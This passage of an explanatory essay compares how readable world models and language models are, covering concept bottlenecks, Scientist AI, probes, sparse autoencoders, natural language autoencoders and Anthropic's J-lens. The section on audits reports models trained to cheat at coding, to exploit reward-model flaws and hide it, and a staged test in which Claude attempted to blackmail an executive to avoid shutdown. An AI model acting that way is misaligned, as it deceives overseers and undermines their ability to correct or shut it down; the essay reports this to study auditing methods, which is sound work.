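
For the current image, the probe was as accurate as the built-in concepts. This counts against the premise that an implicit representation is harder to read, though the probe had the advantage of learning from the true state of every cell. LeWorldModel also had a separate vector for each cell, which Andreoni and colleagues added to match their own design. When LeWorldModel used its original single vector of 192 numbers, the score for all concepts was 0.90 on the current image and 0.34 after 40 predicted steps.

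The gap over 40 steps arose mostly because LeWorldModel had to learn how the game works, and its errors accumulated, while the other model applied the exact rules. This difference also helps explain the planning results. When Andreoni and colleagues changed the door so that it opened and closed at every step, they gave their model the new rules, and it solved 94.9% of the test cases. LeWorldModel, which had no way to receive new rules, solved 7.2%.

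The design assumes that people know every rule exactly, that each concept is visible in a single image, and that the same action in the same state always has the same result. A house meets none of these conditions. The bolt is hidden inside the door frame, a worn lock catches only sometimes, and nobody can write down the rules for what the residents will do next. Andreoni and colleagues suggest adding learned components for whatever the rules don't cover. This would make the design useful in more settings, but a learned component could again pick up signals that nobody has named.

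### When a label means something else

A bottleneck that passes on exactly 20 bits can still mislead an inspector if its labels don't match what the bits represent. Suppose a robot learns the concepts "front door locked" and "back door locked" only from a record of which nights the house was secure and the rule that the house is secure when both doors are locked. If the robot's network swapped the two concepts, it would still satisfy the rule and predict security perfectly, but an insurer who looked up the back door would get the status of the front door. Researchers call such solutions reasoning shortcuts, and Andreoni and colleagues warn that weaker rules may allow more of them.

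A milder case occurred in their smaller game, in which an agent slides across ice until it hits a rock or the edge. An earlier rule-based model, given the same rules and labels, learned to recognise the rocks and the goal almost perfectly but often put the agent in the wrong cell. With 50 recorded games, its F1 score for the agent was 0.20 on the current image and 0.49 after ten predicted steps. The score rose because agents that start in different cells often slide to the same stopping point. Accurate predictions are therefore weak evidence that the labels in the current state are right.

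Engineers can detect some failures without labelled concepts. In one set of ten runs on the ice game without the reward for staying undecided, the seven runs that satisfied the rules had all learned the concepts correctly. Engineers could have discarded the other three because they did not satisfy the rules, without checking any cells. This test works only when the rules are strict enough to rule out wrong meanings.

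A label can also become less accurate as a system continues to learn. Balloch compared the vectors for each concept before and after the robot adapted to a new task, and found that they changed less when the model had concept labels. This evidence is encouraging but indirect, because a vector can stay nearly the same while the network that computes it starts responding to something else, such as a new cup that it mistakes for a bowl. An auditor would need to repeat the accuracy test after each round of learning.

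### World models written as code

A computer can write a program to replace the hand-written rules. Balloch's WorldCloner learns rules that each have a condition, an action and an effect. One rule could be that if an agent holding the yellow key tries to unlock a locked door in front of it, the door becomes unlocked. When an observation contradicts a rule, WorldCloner narrows or deletes that rule and adds another. In an empty grid world, it needed only about 2,000 steps of experience to predict the next state almost perfectly.

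In one test, Balloch changed the lock so that only a blue key would open it. The yellow-key rule failed, so the program replaced it with a rule stating that the action has no effect. After the agent tried the blue key, the program added a rule for that too. An inspector could compare the two lists of rules to see which belief had changed and when, which Dreamer's latent state does not directly show.

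WorldCloner's readable model was competitive with DreamerV2, though not always faster. The DreamerV2 agent adapted to the new key after about 530,000 steps, compared with 980,000 for the WorldCloner agent, but the DreamerV2 agent made more than 200 times as many policy updates. When lava on a shorter route became harmless, the WorldCloner agent found the shortcut after 83,000 steps, and the DreamerV2 agent never found it. In both designs, a neural network chose the actions.

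More recent systems use language models to write the code. Andreoni and colleagues describe a 2025 system by Ahmed and colleagues in which people supply the vocabulary and high-level operations of a game. A language model then writes programs for the detailed transitions, based on examples of what happened, and a conventional planner uses the result. Like WorldCloner, this system starts from a symbolic description of the game, not from images.

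Code therefore makes g readable but doesn't specify how c is obtained. A program can contain a variable called door_locked, but in a real house a neural network would have to set it from camera images and the feel of the handle. If the variable is strictly true or false, little can leak through it, but its meaning could still be wrong in all the ways that a concept's can. Balloch also expects that a complicated machine with continuous motion would need a very large number of rules like WorldCloner's, which would make them harder to read as a whole.

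### Scientist AI in 2025

Natural language has a much larger vocabulary than any list of concepts. Scientist AI, which Bengio is developing at the nonprofit LawZero, uses statements in ordinary language as its readable variables. It is meant to answer questions about the world without pursuing goals of its own, and could be used to check actions that other AI systems propose. Its design has changed since the first full description, which affects where its beliefs are.

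*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) divides the system into a world model and an inference machine, the separation that Bengio had argued for with Hu. The world model is a neural network that generates theories. Each theory is a piece of a causal model, which specifies a set of statements and which of them directly cause which others. The network should generate each theory in proportion to its probability given the data, which depends on how well the theory explains the data and how short it is. Before the data are considered, a theory ten bits longer than another has 1/1,024 of the other's weight.

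The inference machine, another neural network, estimates the answer to a question by averaging over theories:

P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(answer | question, theory)

Suppose the robot finds that the door handle will not turn. One theory, with a weight of 0.8, is that someone has locked the door, so a hard push will not open it. Another, with a weight of 0.2, is that the latch is stiff, so a hard push will open it half the time. The probability that a push opens the door is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. An inspector who could read the theories and their weights would know what the system expected and how it divided its belief between the two explanations.

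Bengio and colleagues expect the theories to be readable because the preference for short ones favours simple mechanisms with few variables, as in human science. But they say a theory could, as a last resort, include the parameters of a specialised machine-learning predictor, which would be as opaque as any other network. They also accept that the inference machine's quick answers will generally be uninterpretable, much as a physicist can judge how water will flow without being able to explain the judgement.

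This design has a bottleneck in training. In principle, the inference machine can learn entirely from examples that the world model generates, in which case everything it knows about the real world has passed through readable theories. But Bengio and colleagues also allow it to train on real text and images, and anything it learns that way could bypass the theories. It also answers questions from its own weights, as in Bengio and Hu's proposal.

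As of 2025, researchers had tried these methods of generating theories only in narrow domains, and only with theories short enough that a network much smaller than those in leading AI systems could write them.

### Scientist AI in 2026

The newer design begins by rewriting ordinary text in the training data so that each claim becomes a record of who made it. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues call this step contextualisation in *The Scientist AI*. For example, "The Sun revolves around the Earth" is false, but it is true that Ptolemy wrote it. If the internet filled up with statements that the Earth is flat, a system trained on contextualised data would learn more about the people making them, without necessarily coming to agree.

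LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes a system that records only direct measurements, the outputs of executed code and proven mathematical results as plain facts. It records everything else as communication acts, which state what someone said, where and when. For example, a household robot would record "At 9:10 the neighbour said that the back door was locked" and treat "The back door is locked" as a latent variable, whose truth it has to estimate.

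The system then has two components, an estimator and a generator. The estimator gives the probability that a statement is true, such as 0.05 for rain in Montreal on a particular day in 2030. The generator proposes hypotheses and arguments for the estimator to evaluate. Only the estimator has to be neutral. The generator may even produce misleading arguments, because the estimator should give them little weight.

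*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) calls these components the Predictor and the Explainer. When the Explainer explains why someone made a claim, it must include the claim being true among the possible causes. The neighbour may have said that the door was locked because it was locked, because they had misremembered, or because they wanted to get home. Training then has to assign a probability to the door being locked, even if it never appears in the data as a fact.

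Fornasiere and colleagues describe a bottleneck in which "predictions must flow through an interpretable structure", a causal model whose variables are sentences. They expect the meaning of each variable to stay fixed because the same words recur in many contexts. For example, a network that used "locked" in a private sense would make errors wherever the word appears, such as in police reports and hotel reviews.

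Reusing words should prevent careless drift in their meaning, and it gives the labels far more support than a few hundred annotated images could. It is less effective against a meaning that is slightly but consistently wrong. If the system took "locked" to mean "does not open when pushed", that meaning would fit nearly everything people write about doors. The difference would appear only with a stiff latch or a heavy box behind the door. Bengio and colleagues assume that factual statements will keep their intended meaning in unfamiliar domains, but they treat this as an assumption that needs testing.

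The bottleneck is also looser than the formula y = g(c) requires. The Predictor can answer directly without an explanation or average over explanations that the Explainer generates. Only the second method produces readable intermediate statements, and the same neural network still estimates how probable each one is.

The larger change from 2025 is to the causal model. In the earlier design, a network wrote theories for the inference machine to learn from. Fornasiere and colleagues describe a later design in which the generator extracts relevant parts of a causal model that were previously only implicit in the estimator. The estimator's weights hold the knowledge, and an inspector sees fragments of it in response to questions. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that his approach requires changing only the training objective and how the data is processed, which suggests that the network itself could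 closely resemble a language model.

An insurer could still learn a lot from such a system. If asked whether the back door was locked at midnight, the system might return a probability of 0.97 and the explanation that a resident had turned the key at ten and nobody had used the door since. The insurer could ask for the probability of each statement and check the explanation for consistency. Training penalises explanations that sound plausible but do not support the conclusion, because the probabilities of the statements must be consistent with one another.

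The insurer could not establish that the explanation is complete. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the Predictor's internal representations may contain beliefs that no statement expresses. This is part of the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to make a model report what it represents rather than what a person would say. The system "may withhold knowledge, but it won't lie", according to the summary of Bengio's talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*.

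That may be enough for Bengio and colleagues' safety argument. They argue that a dangerous Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and that training is unlikely to produce this pattern by accident. An auditor has a harder task, because a single belief the system did not mention could be the reason the door was open.

### What exists of Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues list requirements for contextualisation but do not provide a finished algorithm for it. This is a large gap, because the whole design relies on sorting facts from claims across a huge body of text. Their mathematical results apply to a Predictor that meets stated assumptions. LawZero presents the argument as a formal case, with proposed experiments to test those assumptions.

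Fornasiere and colleagues describe the work as under way, with tests of each component at increasing scale. In July 2026, the chipmaker NVIDIA donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components, according to LawZero (2026). An experimental paper on LawZero's research page reports that existing language models could detect and locate disturbances that researchers had added to their activations. That is relevant to whether models can report on their internal states, but it doesn't test the bottleneck. So far, only arguments support the claim that predictions can flow through readable causal statements at the scale of a leading AI system.

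### Language models with built-in concepts

Some developers put readable concepts inside a language model instead of building a new kind of system. Guide Labs, for example, has released Steerling-8B, a model with eight billion parameters. Its chief executive writes in *Interpretable Intelligence* (Adebayo, 2024; updated March 2026) that the model can break down every prediction into contributions from about 33,000 supervised concepts, 100,000 discovered concepts and a residual. Guide Labs developed an automated system to label training text with concepts, so the meaning of the supervised concepts depends partly on how well that system labels the text.

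The discovered concepts have no names in advance. Adebayo's examples include British spelling, the word "you" in six languages, and broken Unicode (garbled characters that appear when software misreads text). Someone had to work out what these concepts represent after training, as researchers do with the features of an ordinary language model. Adebayo argues that this is easier in Steerling because its training keeps the concepts apart. Unlike "back door locked", though, about three quarters of Steerling's concepts are still not readable by design.

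Guide Labs claims that making Steerling readable reduced its performance only slightly, and that it performs about as well as models trained on 1.5 to 7 times more data. It also claims that suppressing the relevant concepts reduced harmful outputs from 80% to 29%. If that is right, the concepts substantially influence what the model writes. The remaining 29% could come from concepts that nobody thought to suppress, from concepts that carry more information than their names describe, or from the residual. Adebayo doesn't report how much of a typical prediction comes through the residual. An auditor would need that figure to know how much the named concepts leave out.

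One layer of concepts may not be enough for a language model. Yang (2026) argues in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* that it shows only one stage of a computation with many steps, and proposes several readable checkpoints with ordinary neural networks between them. For example, when a customer asks for a refund, an auditor could check the amount the system had settled on before it paid out. Yang requires that changing a checkpoint should change what follows. This ensures that the later steps use the checkpoint, but they could still use other information as well.

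Making the entire network readable would avoid the gaps between checkpoints, but Yang thinks it would reduce the network's capacity too much. A space with d dimensions has only d directions exactly at right angles to one another. If the directions only need to be nearly at right angles, the number available grows exponentially with d. Language models appear to rely on this to represent far more concepts than they have dimensions. Giving each dimension a single meaning would limit the network to d concepts.

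Any set of checkpoints also needs a vocabulary, and nobody has written one that covers everything a general-purpose language model deals with. Yang points to Cyc, a project that began in the 1980s to build a universal symbolic system by hand and has paused in recent years. Yang suggests merging the many specialised vocabularies that already exist. A merged vocabulary would probably include doors, locks and keys, but it might have no term for how one family's back door has to be lifted before the bolt will catch. If the robot needs to know that to secure the house, training will reward it for storing the information somewhere, even if the vocabulary has no term for it.

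## Reading beliefs inside a language model

Nobody writes a list of variables for an ordinary language model, so an inspector has to find out after training what the model represents. According to the comparison premise, this works worse than reading a separate world model. Researchers can now test that premise by checking the model's activations for a single fact, splitting them into concepts, translating them into English prose, or listing the words they make the model more likely to write.

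### Probes for facts and for truth

A fact probe is used to check one fact about the world, such as whether a door is locked. A researcher can build one without training a classifier by subtracting the average activation for stories with an unlocked door from the average for stories with a locked one. The result is a direction in activation space, and the further a new activation lies along it, the more strongly it counts as "locked". Li, Nye and Andreas showed with T5 that fact probes can be accurate.

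A truth probe is meant to be more general, with one probe working for any statement. A researcher records activations while the model processes many true and false sentences, then looks for a direction in those activations that separates the true sentences from the false ones. With a reliable truth probe, an insurer could add "The back door was locked at midnight" to a robot's log and test whether the model treats the sentence as true, without first training a probe on doors.

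A high score can reflect what the probe has learned, not what the model represents. Researchers check for this with a control task, such as giving every object a random label ("wooden door" is always 1, "brass key" is always 0) and training the same kind of probe to predict the labels. Because the labels are random, a probe can predict them only by memorising the names. A score of 95% on locked doors is weak evidence about the model if the probe trained on random labels scores 90%, but much better evidence if that probe scores only 55%.

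A probe that passes this test may still fail on a new kind of statement. When Herrmann and Levinstein retested existing truth probes, for example, accuracy fell to roughly chance on sentences with "not". This is a serious problem for inspection, because people mostly want to use a probe on statements whose truth they don't know.

### More concepts than numbers

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, give a mathematical reason why probes can fail on unfamiliar combinations of concepts. They start from the hypothesis that activations are approximately a weighted sum of concepts:

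y ≈ Wz

Here y is the list of activations, z gives the strength of each concept, and each column of W is one concept's direction. Language models seem to represent more concepts than they have dimensions, so the directions have to overlap. Researchers call this superposition.

Suppose a layer used only two numbers to represent three concepts. "Locked" adds (1, 0), "raining" adds (−0.5, 0.87) and "dark" adds (−0.5, −0.87), each multiplied by the concept's strength. A probe trained on stories with one concept at a time could read "locked" from the first number alone, which is positive for a locked door and negative for rain or darkness. But in a story where "locked" has strength 1 and "raining" has strength 2, the activations are (0, 1.74), and the probe fails to detect "locked" because the first number is zero.

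The information is still there, because only that combination produces (0, 1.74) if at most two concepts are active and no strength is negative. Finding it requires searching through combinations, which a linear probe does not do.

Linear methods need more activations than nonlinear ones to recover a model's active concepts, and the gap grows with the number of active concepts. Barin-Pacela and colleagues consider a model with a million concepts, 100 of them active at once. A nonlinear method would need about 920 activations to recover them, and a linear one would need about 20,000. A typical language model has 4,096. The first two figures are only a rough guide because they were calculated with the unknown constants in the formulas set to 1.

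### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is meant to recover the whole list of concepts without labels. Its encoder turns an activation vector into a much longer list of strengths, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each strength by a learned direction and adds the results. The two are trained together to reproduce the original activations with few non-zero strengths. A direction that corresponds to a recognisable concept is called a feature. A person or another language model names a feature by reading the passages in which it was strongest and working out what they have in common.

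Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder can find a concept that nobody thought to look for. But its reconstruction is never exact, and no feature captures the part it fails to reproduce. It also misses some concepts unpredictably. If an insurer searched the features for one about locks and found nothing, they couldn't tell whether the robot's model lacked the concept or the autoencoder had missed it.

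Results since 2025 have lowered expectations. Barin-Pacela and colleagues cite studies in which simple linear probes classified unfamiliar data better than sparse autoencoders did, and in which autoencoders trained on general text often failed to find concepts that remained valid across subjects. Results were more stable in specialised areas such as medical questions. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) cites AxBench, a 2025 benchmark on which prompting and further training often controlled a model's behaviour better than methods that alter its internal representations.

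To find out which part of the autoencoder was at fault, Barin-Pacela and colleagues built artificial data whose true concepts they knew, and held back some combinations of concepts from training. For example, concepts 1 and 2 might occur together, and so might 2 and 3, but never 1 and 3. The autoencoders did badly on the new combinations. Replacing the encoder, which uses a fixed shortcut, with a proper search for each input did not fix the problem. The same search recovered the concepts almost perfectly when it was given the true directions, so the fault was in the directions the autoencoders had learned, which were substantially wrong.

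An older method learned better directions when there were few concepts but also failed when there were many. On activations from Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, it beat sparse autoencoders on all eight datasets, so there is room for improvement. For now, a feature labelled "locked door" may point partly towards something else, and nobody can check it against the true directions in a real language model because they aren't known.

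### Translating activations into prose

A list of features gives an inspector isolated concepts, while some newer methods produce sentences. An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them, such as "Does the system think anyone is at home?" Researchers must train it on examples for which they already know the answer, for instance because it was in the instructions the other model had just read. Using the oracle on beliefs that nobody can check therefore relies on it generalising beyond those examples, and truth probes have the same problem.

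Anthropic's natural language autoencoders do not require knowing in advance what an activation encodes. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) start with two copies of the model they want to study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation vector in place of a word and describes it in a few short paragraphs. The other, the reconstructor, tries to reproduce the vector from the description alone. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* explains that nobody knows what an activation encodes, so accurate reconstruction is used as a proxy for an accurate description.

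The verbalizer's reward for a description z of an activation vector h is

r(h, z) = −‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

where ĥ(z) is the reconstruction, so a smaller error earns a higher reward. Untrained copies produce nonsense, because the verbalizer has never received an activation as a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both copies on summaries, written by Claude, of the text that led up to each activation. After this stage, the reconstructions account for 30–40% of the variation in the activations. Reinforcement learning raises that to 60–80%.

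The descriptions helped researchers explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. They mentioned the other language well before the model began to write in it, and suggested that the model had assumed the user was not a native English speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data that paired translated questions with untranslated answers.

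Editing a description can also change behaviour. Opus 4.6 was about to end a rhyming couplet with "rabbit", and the description at the end of the first line mentioned this plan. The researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations. This worked about half the time, usually producing a couplet that ended with "mouse" or "house".

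### Descriptions that invent details

Natural language autoencoders also produce false statements. For a passage about a royal dynasty, the description might name a king whom the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that the theme is usually right even when the details are wrong, and that a statement is more likely to be true if it appears in the descriptions of several neighbouring words. These findings can help an inspector decide what to check, but an insurance claim may depend on a detail, and the details are less reliable than the theme.

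The reward does not directly penalize the verbalizer for false claims. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) notes that training favours descriptions that help the reconstructor reduce its error. Suppose a robot's activations represent a secured door. The description "A resident turned the brass key at ten" might lead to a better reconstruction than "something about security", even if there was no brass key and nobody was at home.

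A description can identify an activation without conveying what it represents, much as a barcode identifies a product. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment by Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method. His descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes were better than the descriptions at classifying what the activations represented. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes the same criticism in its title.

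The verbalizer is also a capable language model, so if the activations contain the sentence "The handle does not move", it can infer that the door is locked even if the robot's model did not. Translation is most useful for information that is in the activations but not in the text, because an inspector could read the text in the log.

In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) studied models trained to conceal a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activations from the trained model's, and descriptions of the difference revealed the word for most of the models. But when they built activations by analogy, adding some words and subtracting another, the descriptions usually named the result and rarely mentioned the subtracted word. A method can therefore recover a secret and still give an incomplete account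 of what went into an activation.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, produces single words instead of prose but ties them more directly to the model's computation. Anthropic introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, July 2026).

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token it keeps a list of numbers, the residual stream, that every layer reads and adds to. After the last layer, a fixed matrix W_U converts this list into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine which token the model writes next.

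An older method, the logit lens, applies W_U to the residual stream at an earlier layer, as if the remaining layers did nothing. This works fairly well near the output, but earlier layers encode information differently, so the result there is often gibberish. The J-lens corrects for the layers it skips. For each layer ℓ, Gurnee and colleagues compute

J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ]

Here h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and token t, and h_final,t′ is the residual stream after the last layer, at the same token or a later one. The expression in brackets is a Jacobian, a table of how much a tiny change to each number in h_ℓ,t would change each number in h_final,t′. E is the average over pairs of tokens and 1,000 prompts of ordinary text.

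The average separates what an activation generally tends to make the model output from its effect in one sentence. Suppose a small change raises the score of "key" by 2 in a single prompt that is about to mention a key, and has no effect in the other 999. The average effect is 0.002. A change that raises the score by 0.5 in every prompt has an average effect 250 times as large, so the lens links it with "key" much more strongly.

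To read an activation h_ℓ, a researcher computes

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

The "norm" step rescales the list, and softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The researcher then sorts the vocabulary by these numbers and reads the top entries.

Hugging Face's *J-Space* (2026) compares the two lenses on Gemma 3 4B, an open model with 34 layers. The prompt was "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the logit lens, "spider" appeared only after layer 26. With the J-lens, "Spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first from layers 22 to 24, then "legs" and "claws" replaced it.

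### The J-space

The lens gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction at each layer. There are more tokens than numbers in the residual stream, so many combinations of these directions could produce the same activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of activations that are sums of only a few token directions, usually no more than 25, with no negative weights. The part of an activation that lies in the J-space never accounts for more than 10% of its variation beyond what random directions would explain.

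A word in the readout might only reflect a computation that happens elsewhere. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this possibility to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it. To test for it, the researchers swapped concepts. They measured an activation's strength along the directions for two words, swapped the two strengths, and left the rest of the activation alone. If "spider" had a strength of 5 and "ant" a strength of 1, "spider" would get 1 and "ant" 5.

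Claude Sonnet 4.5 normally completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. After the swap from "spider" to "ant", it answered 6, although neither word was in the prompt or the answer. On 50 prompts that needed a similar unstated step, swapping in a randomly chosen alternative produced the matching answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

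Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the numbers, which suggests that the model used the animal to work out the number. If the direction for "spider" had already contained a little of "8", so that exchanging the animals also exchanged the answers, both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

Gurnee and colleagues also built probes for the unstated concepts without using the lens. They split each probe into the part that lay in the J-space, typically 10–15% of its variation, and the remainder. They then repeated the swaps on 90 prompts with each part:

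| What the researchers swapped | Answers that followed the swap |
|---|---|
| The two words' J-lens directions | 60% |
| The J-space part of the probes | 61% |
| The remainder of the probes | 28% |
| The remainder, with the concept's J-space part held fixed | 6% |

The remainder made up most of the representation but had little effect of its own, so judging the parts' importance by their size would have been misleading.

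### One format for many uses

Ruthenis argued that a capable system should store its concepts in one format that all its parts can use. The J-space gives this idea some support. When the researchers replaced "France" with "China" in the same way on different prompts, Sonnet 4.5 gave Beijing as the capital, Chinese as the language and Asia as the continent. The network's weights also fit this pattern, since in the middle layers the next processing step amplified J-lens directions about ten times as much as random ones.

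But swaps produced the right answer in only 76 of 192 trials across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers. Doubling the strength of the swaps raised this to 101. Most failures involved concepts that were already weak in the readout. Country names worked best and number words worst.

To the extent that Ruthenis was right, the finding weakens the case for a separate component, because the shared format formed inside a language model without anyone having to design it.

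### Behaviour that bypasses the J-space

Other behaviour does not depend on the shared format. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model then named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. An inspector who had read only the altered J-space would have predicted the change of author but wrongly expected the continuation to be in French.

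In a related test, the J-lens did not show a belief that the model was using as it wrote. To continue a text with lines of equal width, a model has to track how many characters it has written. Sonnet 4.5 broke the lines in roughly the right place, but the J-lens showed no numbers. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared, and changing them changed the answer.

The researchers then removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at every token, except those for words the model was about to write. In the heaviest version, accuracy on questions with an unstated step fell almost to zero. Summaries, translations and sonnets became worse than those of an unaltered Haiku 4.5. Performance on multiple-choice tests, sentiment classification and finding answers in a passage barely fell.

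For a household robot, a J-lens would probably work best on unusual decisions, such as what to do about a broken window. A well-practised routine for closing up at night might not appear in the readout, even if it relied on a false belief about the lock.

### Audits of models trained to misbehave

Researchers can test an auditing method on a model deliberately trained to misbehave, because they know what the method should find. Gurnee and colleagues used a model that was first trained on invented documents about cheating on coding tasks and then learned to cheat through reinforcement learning. They gave it 40 ordinary coding requests, made each answer begin with "I", and read the activations at that word. Words such as "fake", "secretly", "fraud" and "trick" appeared strongly in these readings but were almost absent in a comparison model without this training.

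The same words were already common after the model was trained on the invented documents, before the reinforcement learning, so they may partly reflect how much text about cheating it had been trained on. We can't tell from a list of words whether the model intends to deceive or is just preoccupied with deception. This is Chalmers's point that we need to know both the content of a representation and the system's attitude to it.

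A second model had learned to exploit supposed flaws in the systems that score its answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this. "Reward" or "bias" appeared among the top 25 words for all kinds of prompts, including unrelated ones such as "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared in the comparison model, or in the misbehaving model when the logit lens was used instead.

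The lens also revealed unspoken suspicions in a model with no planted goal. In a staged test, Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive who was about to shut it down. "Fake" and "fictional" appeared early in the readout, and the model did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. When the researchers removed these and similar words from the J-space, the model wrote that the situation was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 runs.

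### What outside researchers made of it

Anthropic invited outside experts to comment before publication. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, accepts that models have a working memory for intermediate results and that the J-lens gives useful access to it. But he expects the lens to miss important things and produce many false positives. On this view, the lens is good for suggesting explanations for strange behaviour but poor for confirming them.

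Nanda is less convinced by the blackmail result, because removing the directions for "fake" and "test" may only stop the model from writing those words, and what it writes affects what it does next. Nanda is also not very impressed by the audit of the model that cheated at coding, because that kind of misbehaviour is probably easy to detect. Nanda is impressed by the hidden-goal result, but cautions that planting a goal tends to make a model represent it all the time, so a goal that arose in ordinary training might be harder to notice.

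Nanda and two junior researchers also tried the method on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. They reproduced the results on reporting a chosen word and on reasoning across languages, though some effects were weaker. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, perhaps because the researchers made mistakes or because Qwen is less capable. On questions with an unstated step, swapping the final answers always worked better than swapping the intermediate concepts. This result leaves open the mundane explanation that the earlier timing test had made unlikely for Claude. The broad finding seems to carry over to other models, but the strongest evidence that the J-space carries out reasoning still comes from Anthropic's models.

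Fitting the lens takes few resources, which matters if auditors are to use it routinely. Nanda's group needed only 25 short prompts. Gurnee and colleagues gave the lens to an automated auditor. In Nanda's reading of their results, the lens helped about as much as natural language autoencoders in some cases, but much less in cases of language switching and cheating.

### Words without sentences

Gurnee and colleagues list several limits of their method. The readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network, and the researchers do not know whether those layers contain nothing for the lens to read or the lens fails to read what is there. Even in the middle layers, some of the top words make no sense to them.

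A concept also appears cleanly only if a single token expresses it. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in a text, appears as "prompt" and "injection", which the reader has to put together. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) describes one remedy. It derives a direction for each of several candidate phrases and ranks the phrases against the activation, so it can identify the right phrase only if that phrase is among the candidates.

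A J-lens readout with "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how the concepts fit together, and a longer vocabulary would not change that. If a robot's readout contained "front", "back", "locked" and "open", an insurer could not tell which door was locked and which was open. Shakey's database had a separate statement for each door, and the J-lens does not yet match this part of the database's readability. Natural language autoencoders can produce a full sentence such as "The back door is open", but they can also produce it when nothing in the model corresponds to it.

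### A vocabulary for reading activations

The J-lens works because a language model's outputs are words. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that internal representations line up with the vocabulary because the model can only write tokens, and because most of its input is tokens too. Nanda adds that many parts of the network need to use the same direction for each concept. Any shared direction would work, but the one that makes the model output the word is an obvious choice.

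A model's vocabulary affects what an inspector can see. Qwen has single tokens for whole Chinese phrases, and Nanda's group found a token meaning "what does it mean" near the top of the readout when the model processed ambiguous sentences. An English-based model might represent the same thing but have no token that reveals it.

A simulator trained on sensor data has no such vocabulary. One could calculate an average Jacobian for MuZero, but its outputs are moves and values, so the readout would be a list of moves. For DreamerV3, the readout would be a change in an image, which would not show a bolt inside a door frame. A JEPA predicts only another latent vector. To get the word "locked" from any of these models, someone has to supply labels, as researchers do when they train a probe. A simulator trained on captioned video might be a partial exception.

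On this point, a language model is easier to inspect than a learned simulator. An inspector knows where the simulator is but has to find a way to translate its internal states into human concepts, whereas a language model comes with a rough translation. This advantage may not last if developers train models to reason at length in activations instead of text. Nanda warns that their representations could then drift away from human language.

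The case for a separate world model is stronger when the model has a designed bottleneck. Engineers choose the bottleneck's variables in advance, so if no other information leaks into those variables or bypasses them, an inspector knows that nothing else can affect the prediction. With probes, features, descriptions and lenses, researchers discover a language model's variables one at a time, and none of these methods can establish that they have found them all.

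The amount of variation a method leaves unexplained does not show whether it has missed a particular belief. A natural language autoencoder leaves 20–40% unexplained. The J-space accounts for less than 10% of the variation and can still determine an answer, so the part the autoencoder misses could easily include what the robot believed about the back door.

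## When a latent representation counts as a model of the world

Almost anything that depends on the world carries information about it. Suppose a household robot's microphone picks up a click each time someone moves the bolt of the back door. A probe could determine whether the door is locked by counting the clicks in the recording, but nobody would say that the recording contains a model of the house, because it is the probe that computes the door's state. Similarly, if a probe on a neural network accurately reports whether the door is locked, the network may have computed this itself, or it may only have passed on its input in a form that lets the probe compute it.

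### Two ways to fill in a floor plan

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg address this doubt in their formal definition of a world model. They start with the world itself and an observation function, which turns the state of the world into the network's input. For the robot, the world is the house, and the observation function is everything that the camera, microphone and handle sensor do to produce their readings. They then split the network in two at some layer. The first half turns the readings into activations, and the second half turns the activations into an output, such as commands to the motors:

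house → readings → activations → commands

A world model is a simplified picture of the world, such as a floor plan with a mark for each locked door. The activations contain this model if two ways of filling in the plan agree. A person can walk through the house and mark the doors. Alternatively, the sensors can take their readings, the first half of the network can turn them into activations, and a probe can turn the activations into marks. As an equation, this is

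φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w)))

where w is the state of the house, φ is the person's marking, α is the observation function, f₁ is the first half of the network and g is the probe.

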